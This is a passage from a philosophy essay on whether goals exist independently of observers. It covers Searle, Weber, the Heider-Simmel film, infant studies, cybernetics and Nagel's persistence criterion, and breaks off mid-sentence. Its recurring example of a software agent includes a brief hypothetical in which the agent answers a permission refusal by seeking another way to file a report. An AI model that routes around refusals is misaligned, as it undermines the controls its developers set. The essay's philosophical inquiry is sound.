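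He adds that such an explanation must use ideas the agent has. A historian can't explain why Hitler invaded Russia by citing a mathematical formula that Hitler never knew. Similarly, "eating ants" is a zoologist's description of the anteater's goal, and the animal may only want whatever is giving off a particular smell. In that case the observer chooses the words for the goal, but the want is still the animal's own. An anteater presumably can't have passing on its genes in mind, so on Searle's view that is not one of its goals, however well its behaviour serves it.

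Searle's view partly supports each side of the anteater dispute. The obstacle argument needed a reason to think that the anteater, unlike the river, seeks something, and Searle's reason is that the anteater is consciously hungry. If he is right, it has an obstructed aim even with nobody else within fifty kilometres. But the same view implies that most of Popper's problem-solvers have goals only in the metaphorical sense that a lawn is thirsty, because a plant growing round a stone wants nothing. It also supports those who say that people assign functions to hearts and other organs. In effect, Searle accepts a version of the some-mind claim and rejects the outside-observer claim.

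On Searle's account, the function of an anteater's tongue is observer-relative, like the heart's, but the tongue is an awkward case. Kroes explains that Searle separates functions that come from use, such as a bathtub's, from those that people assign to natural objects when they explain how they work, such as the heart's. No animal uses its heart the way a person uses a bathtub, but an anteater does use its tongue to get ants. If a carpenter's use can give a piece of steel a function, it is hard to see why an anteater's use could not give one to a tongue. Searle usually writes as if only human users counted, but he also says that derived intentionality can come from human or animal agents. The tongue's function would then depend on the anteater's own mind.

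### Computers and falling rocks

Searle applied the same distinction to computers, and his conclusion affects the software agent. His argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* starts from the mathematician Alan Turing's definition of computation as the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules. Inside a computer there are only voltages, which engineers treat as 0s and 1s. Physics has no category of "symbol", and almost any material could serve as one. Searle concludes that people assign computation to physical things rather than discover it in them.

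Hershfield illustrates this with a device from the philosopher Ned Block. It has two inputs and one output, each at either 4 volts or 7 volts. The output is at 4 volts if both inputs are, and at 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes "and". But if 7 volts counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is, so the same device computes "or". The device's physical properties don't determine which labelling is correct.

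Searle's own example is a rock falling off a cliff. It falls a distance

S = ½gt²

in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it would do so without any observers. Someone with a stopwatch can also use the rock to calculate the height of the cliff. If it takes three seconds to land, the cliff is about 44 metres high. The rock has then served as a simple computer, but only for the person with the stopwatch.

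The instruction to file the report is stored in the software agent's memory as a string of symbols. If Searle is right, it is an instruction only because people treat it as one, and otherwise there is just a complicated electronic circuit. People can still explain what the agent does by mentioning its program, as they might explain a computer's behavior by saying which text editor it is running. Searle thinks such explanations work because they refer indirectly to what the programmers intended.

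Searle also suggested that on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its moving molecules would match the program's structure. In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 1996), Endicott replies with a distinction that a referee suggested. A wall may have the capacity to implement a program, in that its states could be matched with the program's steps, but a computer actually implements the program because the stored program interacts causally with the rest of the machine. Searle accepts that a stricter definition could rule out the wall, but says the computer's circuit would still contain symbols only for someone who reads it that way.

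Endicott also accuses Searle of using "intrinsic" in at least three senses. It can mean that lower-level facts settle whether something has a feature, that physicists could define the feature in their own terms, or that the feature is real. A feature can be intrinsic in one sense but not another. Being a predator is a real feature, since foxes ate rabbits before there were people, but physicists have no definition of "predator". The confusion matters for functions too, because in the 1995 book Searle moves quickly from saying that functions are not intrinsic to physics to saying that conscious observers and users assign them from outside. He needs the argument about value to reach the second claim, and the remark about physics adds little to that argument.

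Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, makes a similar complaint but thinks Searle is right on an important point. A machine computes whether or not anyone is watching it, but only if someone has at some time matched its electrical states with digits. Engineers choose arbitrarily which voltage stands for 0, but once they have chosen, what the machine computes is an objective fact. Preston compares this to a central bank deciding that certain pieces of paper are currency. On this view, the software agent's instruction would keep its meaning even if everyone who could read it had died.

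We would still have to say whose decision counts. Kroes gives the example of a coin that someone uses to turn a screw. Searle agrees that the coin is not a screwdriver, although it has the right shape and someone is using it as one. The reason may be that its makers designed it as money, but Kroes asks why their intentions should count for more than the user's. The software agent's user wants the report in the folder, while the company that built the agent may want it to stop when it lacks permission. If the agent's goals come only from other people's intentions, it seems to have both goals, and Searle gives no rule for deciding which is *the* goal.

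Searle's argument that computation is observer-relative also fails to show that machines lack goals of their own. If someone built a real version of Cox's mine-clearing vehicle, swapping the labels on its voltages would change which calculations its circuits count as performing, but the vehicle would still steer to the mine. Searle himself says that thermostats, unlike computers, are defined by their physical effects. His reason for denying that a thermostat or a vehicle has a goal of its own must therefore be that having a goal requires a mind. People who disagree with him about machines would need to attack this separate claim.

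### Naming the goal state

Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, accepts for the sake of argument that values depend on minds, but denies that functions therefore do. He thinks that "the function of the heart is to pump blood" is an incomplete sentence. A complete one has four parts:

F(X, G, S, φ): the function of X, with respect to goal state G in system S, is to φ.

In the case of the heart (X), the system (S) might be the circulatory system, the goal state (G) its capacity to carry oxygen and nutrients, and the activity (φ) pumping blood. The function statement is true if the circulatory system's having that capacity depends partly on the heart's pumping blood. If no goal state is specified, the statement is neither true nor false, just as "the function of X is to regulate blood sugar" is neither until someone says what X is. Weber thinks this could explain why biologists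 sometimes agree about all the other facts but disagree about a function, because they may have different goal states in mind.

Searle's imaginary changes of value are much less persuasive on this analysis. The function of the heart with respect to thumping is to beat, and the function of a tumour with respect to an early death is to grow. Both statements are true now. A society that worshipped noise or valued death would not make them true, though it might take more interest in them. Weber says that Searle has confused whether such statements are true with whether they are worth knowing.

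Because G can be almost any lasting state of an organism, this account implies a huge number of functions. Weber accepts this drawback because most truths on any subject are of no scientific interest.

Searle also challenged others to say what "function" adds to "cause" apart from a value. Weber answers that functions involve dependence that is not always causal. For example, circulation depends on pumping because pumping is part of it, not because pumping causes it from outside. "Function" is useful because it covers both causal and non-causal dependence, much as "cause" covers pushing, scraping and shattering.

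Weber's account still faces two difficulties. When a patient is on dialysis, their fluid balance no longer depends on their kidneys, but most people would say that regulating it is still what kidneys are for. Weber mentions this case but sets it aside. He also believes that functions involve no "supposed to" beyond the fact that a part may fail to do what it is capable of. But "supposed to" is exactly what Searle said the word "function" added in the fourth step. A defender of Searle could say that Weber has given an objective account of dependence rather than of function.

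For the anteater, the important question is where the goal state G comes from. Weber warns readers not to take "goal state" too literally. He uses the phrase for want of a better one, and thinks that treating organisms as goal-directed systems only confuses the issue. He also restricts the system S to biological systems. Without that restriction, if G were the river reaching the sea, a crack in the dam would have the function of letting water through. The analysis works as well for the river as for the heart because it doesn't require the system to aim at G.

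Once the goal state G is specified, then, the truth of Weber's function statement doesn't depend on an observer. It is relative to the goal, much as the train passenger's speed is relative to the track. But someone still has to specify G, and Weber's analysis gives no reason to choose one goal state over another. We can measure the passenger's speed without knowing whether the track or the seat is the passenger's *own* frame of reference. But the wall is a problem for the anteater only if being fed is the anteater's own goal, and an observer can't make it the anteater's goal by choosing it as G.

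Searle's account of hunger can fill this gap, although he did not offer it for that purpose. If the anteater wants food, it has a goal state of its own. Whether the tongue contributes to that state or the wall prevents it is then a matter of fact, as Weber says. Someone who holds that the anteater has a problem can accept both claims without appealing to an outside observer.

A plant or a bacterium probably wants nothing, so Weber's blank stays open for it unless something other than a mind can fill it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, most accounts since Darwin have tried to explain talk of purposes in natural terms, and some look for the standard in an organism's evolutionary history or in how it maintains itself. For the software agent, the user, the developers and anyone studying it can each fill in the blank differently. Every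 resulting statement about what the agent's parts contribute may be true, but none of them shows that the agent has a goal of its own.

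## Do people project purposes onto nature?

When no goal is given, observers usually supply one. They say that a storm is angry, a virus wants to spread or a car refuses to start, often before they have thought about it. According to the projection argument, people see goals so readily that seeing one is weak evidence that it exists.

Searle's argument was about what goals are, but the projection argument is about how far to trust people who report them. It would apply even if goals existed independently of observers, as mass does. A zoologist who watches the anteater claw at the wall has a strong impression that it is after the ants. That impression is weak evidence of a goal if she would have the same impression of something without one.

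### A triangle shut in a house

The best-known evidence comes from a film about two and a half minutes long. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, cut two triangles and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them, frame by frame, moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, usually people, though two described birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a girl. The other student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but near the end she called the large triangle "he" and wrote that it broke out after "finding no opening".

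In one scene, the large triangle is inside the rectangle and the flap stays shut. All 33 of the other students wrote that the triangle was shut in and trying to get out. They saw a problem much like the anteater's, with a wall between the triangle and its aim, but the triangle was a piece of cardboard that the experimenters moved by hand.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. This is weaker evidence, because Heider and Simmel also asked them why the two triangles fought. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and their stories varied much more. Viewers tended to treat whichever shape moved first as the cause, so a scene in which the large triangle hit the small one looked like the small one hitting the large one when the film was reversed.

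The students may not have been mistaken. Someone who writes that a man chases a girl may be retelling a story, as people do when they say that a cartoon cat wants the canary. But storytelling doesn't explain everything, because according to a review, *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, adults could not help seeing hostile intent in V shapes that moved in certain ways, and this made them worse at tracking several moving objects.

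The basic finding has held up. In *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, 66 people wrote about 32 new colour videos and again described the shapes in social terms without prompting. Some people did this much more than others, and some videos elicited it more. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) also reports that people disagree about which animations are social. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence these judgements in a way that is stable for each person but differs between people. Some of what people see therefore comes from the viewer. That alone doesn't make it an illusion, since people also differ in how well they hear high notes, which are real.

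### How weak is the evidence?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much an impression of a goal should count:

odds after = odds before × P(impression if there is a goal) ÷ P(impression if there is none).

Suppose people always see a goal when there is one. In the first group, 33 of 34 saw goals where there were none, so people are only 1 ÷ (33/34), or about 1.03, times as likely to see a goal when there is one as when there isn't. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that a goal was present would raise that only to 50.7 per cent after seeing one. If people saw nonexistent goals at that rate in everything they looked at, the projection argument would be almost completely right.

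But the rate of 33 in 34 comes from one film, and its makers described a scene in it as a fight. People would presumably tell far fewer stories about a film of gravel sliding down a slope. If people saw goals in only one in ten of the goalless things they met, the ratio would be 10, and the same person would move from 50 per cent to 91 per cent. None of these experiments measures the rate outside the laboratory, because the researchers chose or made what people looked at.

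The original film also shows that viewers are selective about which things they see as having goals. When a shape opened the door, the two moved together, yet every viewer thought the shape was moving the door. Heider and Simmel explain this by the fact that the shapes often moved on their own and the door never did. Moving without a push is a fallible but real sign of having a goal, since anteaters move by themselves and stones generally do not.

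The projection argument can weaken a reason for believing in the anteater's goal, but it provides no reason to think that the goal is absent. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may also go off in a fire, so the noise alone isn't enough to tell whether the house is burning.

### What babies expect of a circle

People start seeing goals before they can talk. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which one shape jumped over an obstacle to reach another. Then they removed the obstacle. In one test, the shape made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in the other it went straight to the second shape. Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these babies looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times.

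This suggests that the babies took the jump as a way of getting past an obstacle and expected the shape to stop jumping when the obstacle was gone, and had not simply learned how the shape moved. If so, one-year-olds can already recognise something like a problem in the broad sense, a goal with something in the way. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, 40 per cent of infants lifted a non-human agent over a barrier at least once, compared with 23 per cent in a control condition, so infants sometimes move things over barriers for other reasons.

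However, looking times are hard to interpret. Liu and Spelke (2017) consider the simpler possibility that babies start with assumptions about how goal-directed movement looks, such as that it runs along a flat surface towards the goal, and learn about efficiency later. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* found that measuring how long babies look at an event and measuring where they look in advance can lead to different conclusions about what they expect. It is also unclear whether babies think they are watching real agents or a depiction of agents, a question that *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* leaves open.

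The babies' idea of a goal may not involve a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that babies first explain an action only by its outcome (the chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side"), and later extend this to explanations that mention a want ("it wanted to be on the other side"). This is evidence against one easy defence of the some-mind claim, that nobody can think of a goal without thinking of a mind that has it. But people can think of many things that don't exist, so this isn't evidence that mindless goals exist.

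### Scientists in a hurry

Adults also see purposes in nature, even physical scientists, who usually reject teleological explanations (those that explain a thing by what it is for). In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found that scientists accepted more unwarranted teleological explanations under time pressure than when they could take their time, as did scholars in the humanities. They interpret this as evidence of a default way of thinking that scientific training holds back but doesn't remove.

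Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, found the same effect of time pressure in 157 psychology students. The students judged nine false purpose statements mixed in with other sentences. Those who had to answer within two seconds accepted 5.86 of the nine on average, while those who had to wait ten seconds before answering accepted 4.52. So even the students who had time to think accepted about half of the false statements.

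Davenport and Coley also had some students read a short text about when purpose explanations are appropriate and make up a few of their own. They expected this to make the students more accepting of such explanations, but those students accepted an average of 4.66 false statements, compared with 5.55 for students who read an unrelated text. Even a short lesson can apparently weaken the habit.

Agreement with a sentence is also a rough measure of belief. For example, a student who has two seconds to judge the sentence "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" may read "so that" as "with the result that", which would make the sentence true.

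A larger difficulty is that researchers must decide which purpose statements are false before they can count mistakes. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes the usual rule, which treats purposes as uncontroversial for things people make, such as chairs, and for biological traits, such as eyes. Searle would object to treating the purpose of eyes as a plain fact about nature, while Popper, who thought that plants solve problems, might allow more purposes than the rule does. An experiment can't settle their disagreement about where to draw the line if it scores answers by a line drawn in advance.

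### Ant baseball

The philosopher of biology John Wilkins thinks that some biologists project purposes too. In *Do bacteria think*, he imagines someone who sees ants in a newly found nest doing something like baseball and calls it "ant baseball". The name is harmless until someone else uses baseball's rulebook to draw conclusions about the ants. For example, that person might expect the ants to change sides after three outs.

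Wilkins thinks people make the same mistake when they say that bacteria think. Bacteria in a community affect what their neighbours do by releasing chemicals, as nerve cells do. The researcher Pamela Lyon argues that what bacteria do is therefore a form of cognition, as basic to life as respiration. Wilkins accepts the resemblance but denies that anything else about cognition follows from it.

Wilkins makes a similar complaint about evolution. In *Are species intelligent?*, Schull (1990) suggested that it may be scientifically fruitful to think of plant and animal species as intelligent, because a species evolves in something like the way an animal learns. Schull argued that species compare very favourably with intelligent animals in how they adapt to their surroundings. Wilkins considers this a fancy way of saying that populations reach an adaptive peak, a combination of traits that no small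 change would improve, and stay there.

Schull and his critics are partly addressing different questions. Schull claims that it would be fruitful for science to treat species as intelligent, and he subtitled his reply to critics "Not a yes or no question". Comparing species to intelligent beings can suggest good experiments even if species have no goals. But the comparison wouldn't justify saying that a species wants to survive, because the only evidence for that would be our having called it "intelligent".

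At a conference in 2006, Wilkins asked the bacteriologist James Shapiro what would be lost if biologists described bacterial communities without loaded terms like "knowledge" and "problem". Wilkins thinks nothing would be lost, while Shapiro and Lyon think a great deal would.

The test works well for the river. "The river seeks the sea" can become "water flows downhill" without losing anything. It also works fairly well for Popper's microbes, since "the population solved the problem of penicillin" can become "the resistant cells survived and multiplied". The anteater is harder, because a list of its movements would leave out that clawing at one mound and walking to the next both tend to end in a meal. Adding that fact brings the description close to saying that the animal is after food.

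Neutral words are also hard to find. Wilkins proposes that bacteria do not solve problems but "adapt their interactions to deal with changes in the environment", using machinery that evolved for that purpose. He admits that "machinery" and "purpose" are metaphors but does not comment on "deal with", which seems to mean coping with a difficulty.

Even a clear result would be about the vocabulary rather than the goal. Wilkins also accepts goals in nervous systems that can model the world and choose a course of action before acting. An anteater may well have such a nervous system, so someone could accept everything he says about bacteria and still think the anteater has a problem.

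### Learning to see what ants are doing

Biologists who study behaviour cannot avoid the question, because they have to say what an animal is doing before they can investigate why. *Wittgenstein and Ant-Watching* (1992) describes how the ant researcher Deborah Gordon learned to do this. At first, she saw small dark objects moving at random. She listed what they seemed to be doing, watched them in different places and conditions, and gradually reduced her long list to four activities: foraging, maintaining the nest, working on the refuse pile and patrolling. After that, she could no longer see the ants as she had at first.

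Gordon doubts that she worked this out from separate observations the way scientific papers imply. The ants would suddenly "click into a pattern", and she thinks her upbringing helped supply the patterns. When an ant looks to her like the cartoon cat going for the canary, she sees a predator. This seems to be the danger raised in the projection argument.

But Gordon could also find out that she was wrong about what the ants were doing. Every morning, some ants went straight along the foraging trail, while others zigzagged and made little progress. She took the zigzagging ants for confused foragers. One summer, she put out piles of birdseed at different times of day. The zigzagging ants pounced on the seeds, and a stream of ants soon came to collect more. Later in the day, only the direct foragers were on the trail, and they walked past the seeds. She concluded that the zigzagging ants were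 patrollers looking for new food, and that the others had already settled where they were going.

Gordon learned something from the birdseed that she might not have learned from more watching. "Confused forager" and "patroller" were both a human observer's descriptions, but they led to different expectations about what the ants would do with a new pile of food, and the ants behaved as "patroller" implied. Heider and Simmel's students could not have tested their descriptions this way. If one of them had opened the door for the large triangle, it would have stayed where it was until somebody moved it. An opponent can still say that Gordon discovered only how the ants respond to seeds, and that "looking for food" is her interpretation. Even so, "patroller" was a better interpretation than "confused forager" because it fit what the ants did.

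A wrong idea of what animals are doing can spoil a study without anyone noticing. Gordon criticises researchers who counted the ants returning to the nest with and without food to test whether ants forage efficiently. They treated every ant without food as an unsuccessful forager. Ants do forage, but the researchers also attributed that goal to patrollers and nest workers that had never been looking for food.

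Gordon also separates seeing what an animal is doing from imagining how it feels. When ants repeatedly rebuild a damaged nest, she imagines that she would find it discouraging, but the ants never seem discouraged. She could be wrong about how they feel and still be right that they are rebuilding the nest. Searle would say that this leaves out what matters, because an ant that feels nothing has no goal of its own. Gordon cannot answer him with her method, because watching how ants respond to birdseed shows only what they do, not whether they want anything.

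### Bias in the other direction

People can also be too slow to see goals. A reader's comment under Wilkins's post describes two ways of making human beings the measure of everything. One is to think that ants must be like us because they act in similar ways, and the other is to think that whatever ants do can't be what we do, because they are only ants. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes something like the second habit in research on animal minds, where scientists have often compared animals with human children and set tasks that suit human strengths. An animal may do badly on such a task only because its strengths differ from ours.

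In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam make a recent projection argument about intelligence. They think people call a solution intelligent when it surprises them, and conclude that "We hallucinate intelligence". They also notice that people stop calling an animal's behaviour intelligent once they know how the animal does it, as when ants turn out to be following chemical trails.

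If surprise at what ants do is a poor reason to call them intelligent, no longer being surprised is also a poor reason to stop calling them that. Similarly, explaining the anteater's hunger by its hormones and nerves is a poor reason to deny that it wants food. Human hunger also involves hormones and nerves, and few people conclude from this that humans don't want food.

Desmond and Haslam raise doubts about intelligence but not about goals. They describe animals as achieving goals and solving their own problems, and say that people are surprised by how well the animals do it. One of their examples is *Portia*, a jumping spider that can plan a complicated route to its prey and keep to it after the prey is out of sight. They point out that people's surprise doesn't change what the spiders had been doing all along. Any evidence that the spider has a goal has to come from the routes it takes.

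## Can a goal be read off the way a system behaves?

If the evidence for a spider's goal is the routes it takes, perhaps having a goal is just behaving in a certain way. An anteater that claws when licking fails would then have a goal, regardless of whether it wants anything or anyone is watching. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have tried to describe the right kind of behaviour without using words like "want" or "aim". They have had difficulty finding a description that fits the anteater but not the river.

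### Torpedoes, clocks and snakes

The first influential attempt dates from the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft device that had to predict from a plane's track where it would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they wrote a short essay on purpose, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed classifying the behaviour of animals and machines by their inputs and outputs, whatever their materials or internal structure.

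"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a thing's behaviour purposeful if the thing itself supplies the energy for it and the behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It defines a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. An anteater's goal, for example, would be for its tongue and the ants to be in the same place.

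The phrase "may be interpreted" is awkward if the definition is supposed to work without observers, because interpreting requires an observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that it is vague, but they deny that purposes are a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses the purpose and leaves the muscles to carry it out, and they call this a physiological fact. The example is convincing, but mainly because readers know what deciding to drink is like from their own experience rather than from watching an arm move.

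Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that a designer's intention is not enough to give a machine a goal. A clock serves a purpose for the people who made it, but its hands go round without heading for any final position. A gun can serve a purpose too, but someone can also fire it at random. They call a torpedo that seeks out its target intrinsically purposeful. A machine's goal can even conflict with its designer's intention. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites a later remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's wishes.

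The torpedo has negative feedback. The gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, in a way that tends to close the gap. In a simple version, a machine that is off course by an error e makes a correction of k times that error, which leaves

new error = (1 − k) × e.

If k is 0.5, the machine corrects half of its error at each step, so an error of 10 metres shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If k is 2.5, the machine overshoots. An error of 10 becomes −15, then 22.5, and the machine moves from side to side in widening swings. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses its goal in this way. They compare it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Such a patient carries a glass towards the mouth in larger and larger swings until the water spills.

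The thermostat has negative feedback, and so does an anteater following a scent to a mound. The river apparently doesn't, because nothing about the distant sea affects how the water moves in the hills. But feedback doesn't always show in the movement. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count this as purposeful, although they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They avoid a contradiction by requiring signals from the goal only "at some time". The snake presumably saw the frog before it struck, but someone who watched only the strike could not tell that it had.

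The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticized the definitions used by Rosenblueth and colleagues in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. They had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. Their definition of a goal relied on the word "correlation", which they left undefined and which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense of the word, almost any stopping point would count as a goal. Midnight would be the goal of a clock that breaks at midnight, because the clock has reached a definite relation to that time.

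In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections by asking what important difference it would make whether a person or a mechanism was steering a car that was following a man to run him down. It makes no difference to the steering or to the man, but their description of the car already includes its goal of running him down. A driver who wanted to return the man's dropped wallet might follow the same track until the last few metres.

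### The same end by different routes

A single path of behavior is consistent with many goals, so later theorists looked at how a system behaves across different circumstances. The best-known versions of this approach, by Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961, revised in 1977), rely on two properties. As Tugby defines them, a system is **plastic** with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is **persistent** if it compensates for disturbances within some range and so stays on course for the outcome.

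Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) sets out Nagel's version step by step. It is easiest to follow with one of Nagel's examples, the control of water in a mammal's blood, which Bedau describes in *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

1. Name the system S and a state G that it can be in. Here G is "the blood is about 90 per cent water".
2. List the parts that affect G, and let a variable stand for the condition of each. The kidneys take water out of the blood at one rate, and the muscles release water into it at another.
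3. Find the changes in one variable that would take the system out of G if the other variables stayed the same. Nagel calls these primary variations. An example is a sudden rise in the water coming into the blood after a long drink.
4. Check whether the other variables then change so that the system stays in G or heads back to it. After the drink, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less.

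If they do, S is "directively organised" towards G. S may be able to handle a wide or narrow range of variations, so Nagel allows degrees of directive organisation.

None of the steps mentions a want or a mind. Experimenters can also test for these properties by blocking one route and watching whether the system takes another, much as Gordon used birdseed to test her idea about the zigzagging ants. *Teleology* adds that they can do this before they know what any of the parts are for. If the method works, it explains where goal states come from, which Weber did not do when he made functions relative to them.

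The anteater easily passes the test of persistence because it can approach the mound from any side, claw at a softer patch if the first is too hard, and walk to another mound if it has to. The thermostat passes within a smaller range of conditions, since it can cope with an open window in autumn but perhaps not in January. The software agent passes if it responds to a refusal by looking for another way to file the report rather than giving up.

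A river also shows plasticity and persistence. Rain that falls almost anywhere in its basin ends up in the sea. If a boulder rolls into the channel, the water goes round it, and if someone builds a dam, the water rises until it spills over the top. If plasticity and persistence were enough for having a goal, the river would have the goal of reaching the sea, and the dam would be a problem for it.

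### Looking for something that is not there

The definitions can also be too narrow. Suppose the anteater opens a mound whose colony has died out. It claws and licks as it would at any other mound, but there are no ants to reach by any route. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal, and here there are no ants to produce them. People also look for things that have never existed, such as the fountain of youth, and critics since Taylor have asked how such a search can have a goal under definitions like these.

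This objection need not refute the feedback theory if the goal is a state rather than an object. A cold room contains no air at 20 °C either, but the thermostat works because its setting represents the missing temperature. Something in the anteater may likewise register that its tongue has come back empty. Tugby mentions a proposal of this kind, on which every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and objects that very simple systems can hardly have representations in a literal sense. Anyone who accepts the proposal also has to look inside the system to find its goal, and so is no longer reading the goal off the system's behaviour.

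Another solution is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. The anteater at the dead mound would eat ants if there were any. Tugby examines this idea with an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. On this view, catching a mouse is the cat's goal if and only if the cat would catch one that came out.

Tugby describes two difficulties with this suggestion. First, the cat's owner might be standing by with salmon, ready to offer it the moment a mouse appears. The cat would then ignore the mouse and go for the salmon, so the suggestion wrongly implies that it was not waiting for a mouse. Second, as Scheffler observed, the cat would go for a bowl of cream if someone put one down, so the suggestion wrongly implies that it is crouching there to get cream.

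Requiring that nothing gets in the way doesn't help much. A list of possible obstacles would never end, and if an obstacle is simply whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Watching the cat on other days helps more. If it waits at mouseholes and never at the refrigerator, it is more likely to be after mice than cream. That is good evidence about the cat, but it doesn't make the goal of this particular crouch a pattern of movements. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property that explains what the cat would do in each case. Such a property could exist without observers, but behaviour would be only a sign of it.

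Systems can also be persistent about the wrong thing. Tugby borrows Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that always wounds its prey but never manages to kill it. Judged by results, the bird's goal is to wound. Similarly, a thermostat with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 25 °C in all weather while its dial is set to 20 °C. By Nagel's test, its goal is 25 °C. The occupants would say its goal is 20 °C and it is broken, but they are relying on the dial or the manufacturer's intention, neither of which is part of how the room's temperature behaves.

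### A ball in a bowl

The standard counterexample is a ball in a bowl. It settles at the bottom from any side, and after any push that doesn't send it over the rim. The ball is plastic and persistent with respect to reaching the bottom, yet hardly anyone thinks it is trying to get there. Bedau points out that such cases are everywhere, because many physical systems return to some balance after a disturbance. Nagel agreed that if all of them counted as goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

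Nagel therefore added that the variables controlling the system must be independent. Within limits, the value of one at a given moment has to be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Near the bottom of a round bowl, the force pulling the ball back is roughly

F = −mgx ÷ R,

where m is the ball's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, x its distance from the lowest point and R the radius of the bowl's curve. Once x has a value, F has one too, so the disturbance and the correction are not independent. In a thermostat they seem to be. A room at 15 °C is compatible with a heater that is on and with one that is off, and only the wiring makes the heater respond to the cold.

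This looks like the difference we wanted, but Bedau shows that it is hard to state. He tries several readings of Nagel's condition.

- *At least two independent variables control the system.* This excludes the plain ball, but not a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Nor does it exclude a ball in a bowl that is rocking on a pond.
- *At least two independent forces restore the system.* This excludes the rubber pendulum. It lets in a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.
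- *The restoring forces are also coordinated.* This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the control of water in the blood as well, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
- *The disturbances are independent of the corrections.* This excludes the ball and the pendulums, but also most systems that do have goals, because in a working system the correction has to match the disturbance.

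Nagel's later version makes an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any speed of the engine is compatible with any position of the arms. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl, because if we smash it, the ball's position no longer determines a force back to the centre. The ball therefore has a goal on Nagel's later version. Some forms of the independence condition exclude the ball, but Bedau argues that none of them excludes all the systems that lack goals while keeping the ones that have them.

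The condition also has a weakness that matters more for the debate about observers, which is that it depends on what scientists currently know. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, explains that Nagel meant variables that no *known* law of nature connects, and that Nagel accepted this dependence. Taken literally, the condition implies that a system could lose its goal because a physicist discovered a law. Referring to all laws of nature, known or not, would avoid this problem. However, in a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalls that people before Newton thought falling bodies had goals, and he leaves open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis.

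If no extra condition works, perhaps a system has a goal only when it is plastic and persistent and someone takes an interest in where it ends up. Bedau gives three reasons against this. On this view, there would be no goal-directed systems without people. Living things that nobody ever discovers would have no goals, and there are probably some. And someone could care a lot about whether a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the ball a goal. A defender of the observer view will accept the first point, and perhaps the second. The third is harder to accept, because it means that human interest doesn't distinguish the anteater from the ball either.

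*Teleology* raises the opposite possibility, that goal-directedness comes in degrees and the ball has a little of it. The ball recovers from small pushes inside the bowl but can't climb back in from the table, whereas a homing missile can cope with far more. This view is consistent and needs no observer. But it makes the obstacle argument much less interesting, because the dammed river would have the same kind of problem as the anteater, only slighter.

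### Squeezing the future

Yudkowsky regards goals as mentalistic and defines an optimisation process without mentioning them, as one that squeezes the future into a narrow region. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says the idea came to him while he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen without thinking about them. He already had two other examples, human intelligence and natural selection, and looked for what all three had in common.

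Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) gives a way to measure the squeezing. List the possible outcomes and rank them from best to worst. Then count those that are at least as good as the one that happened, and calculate

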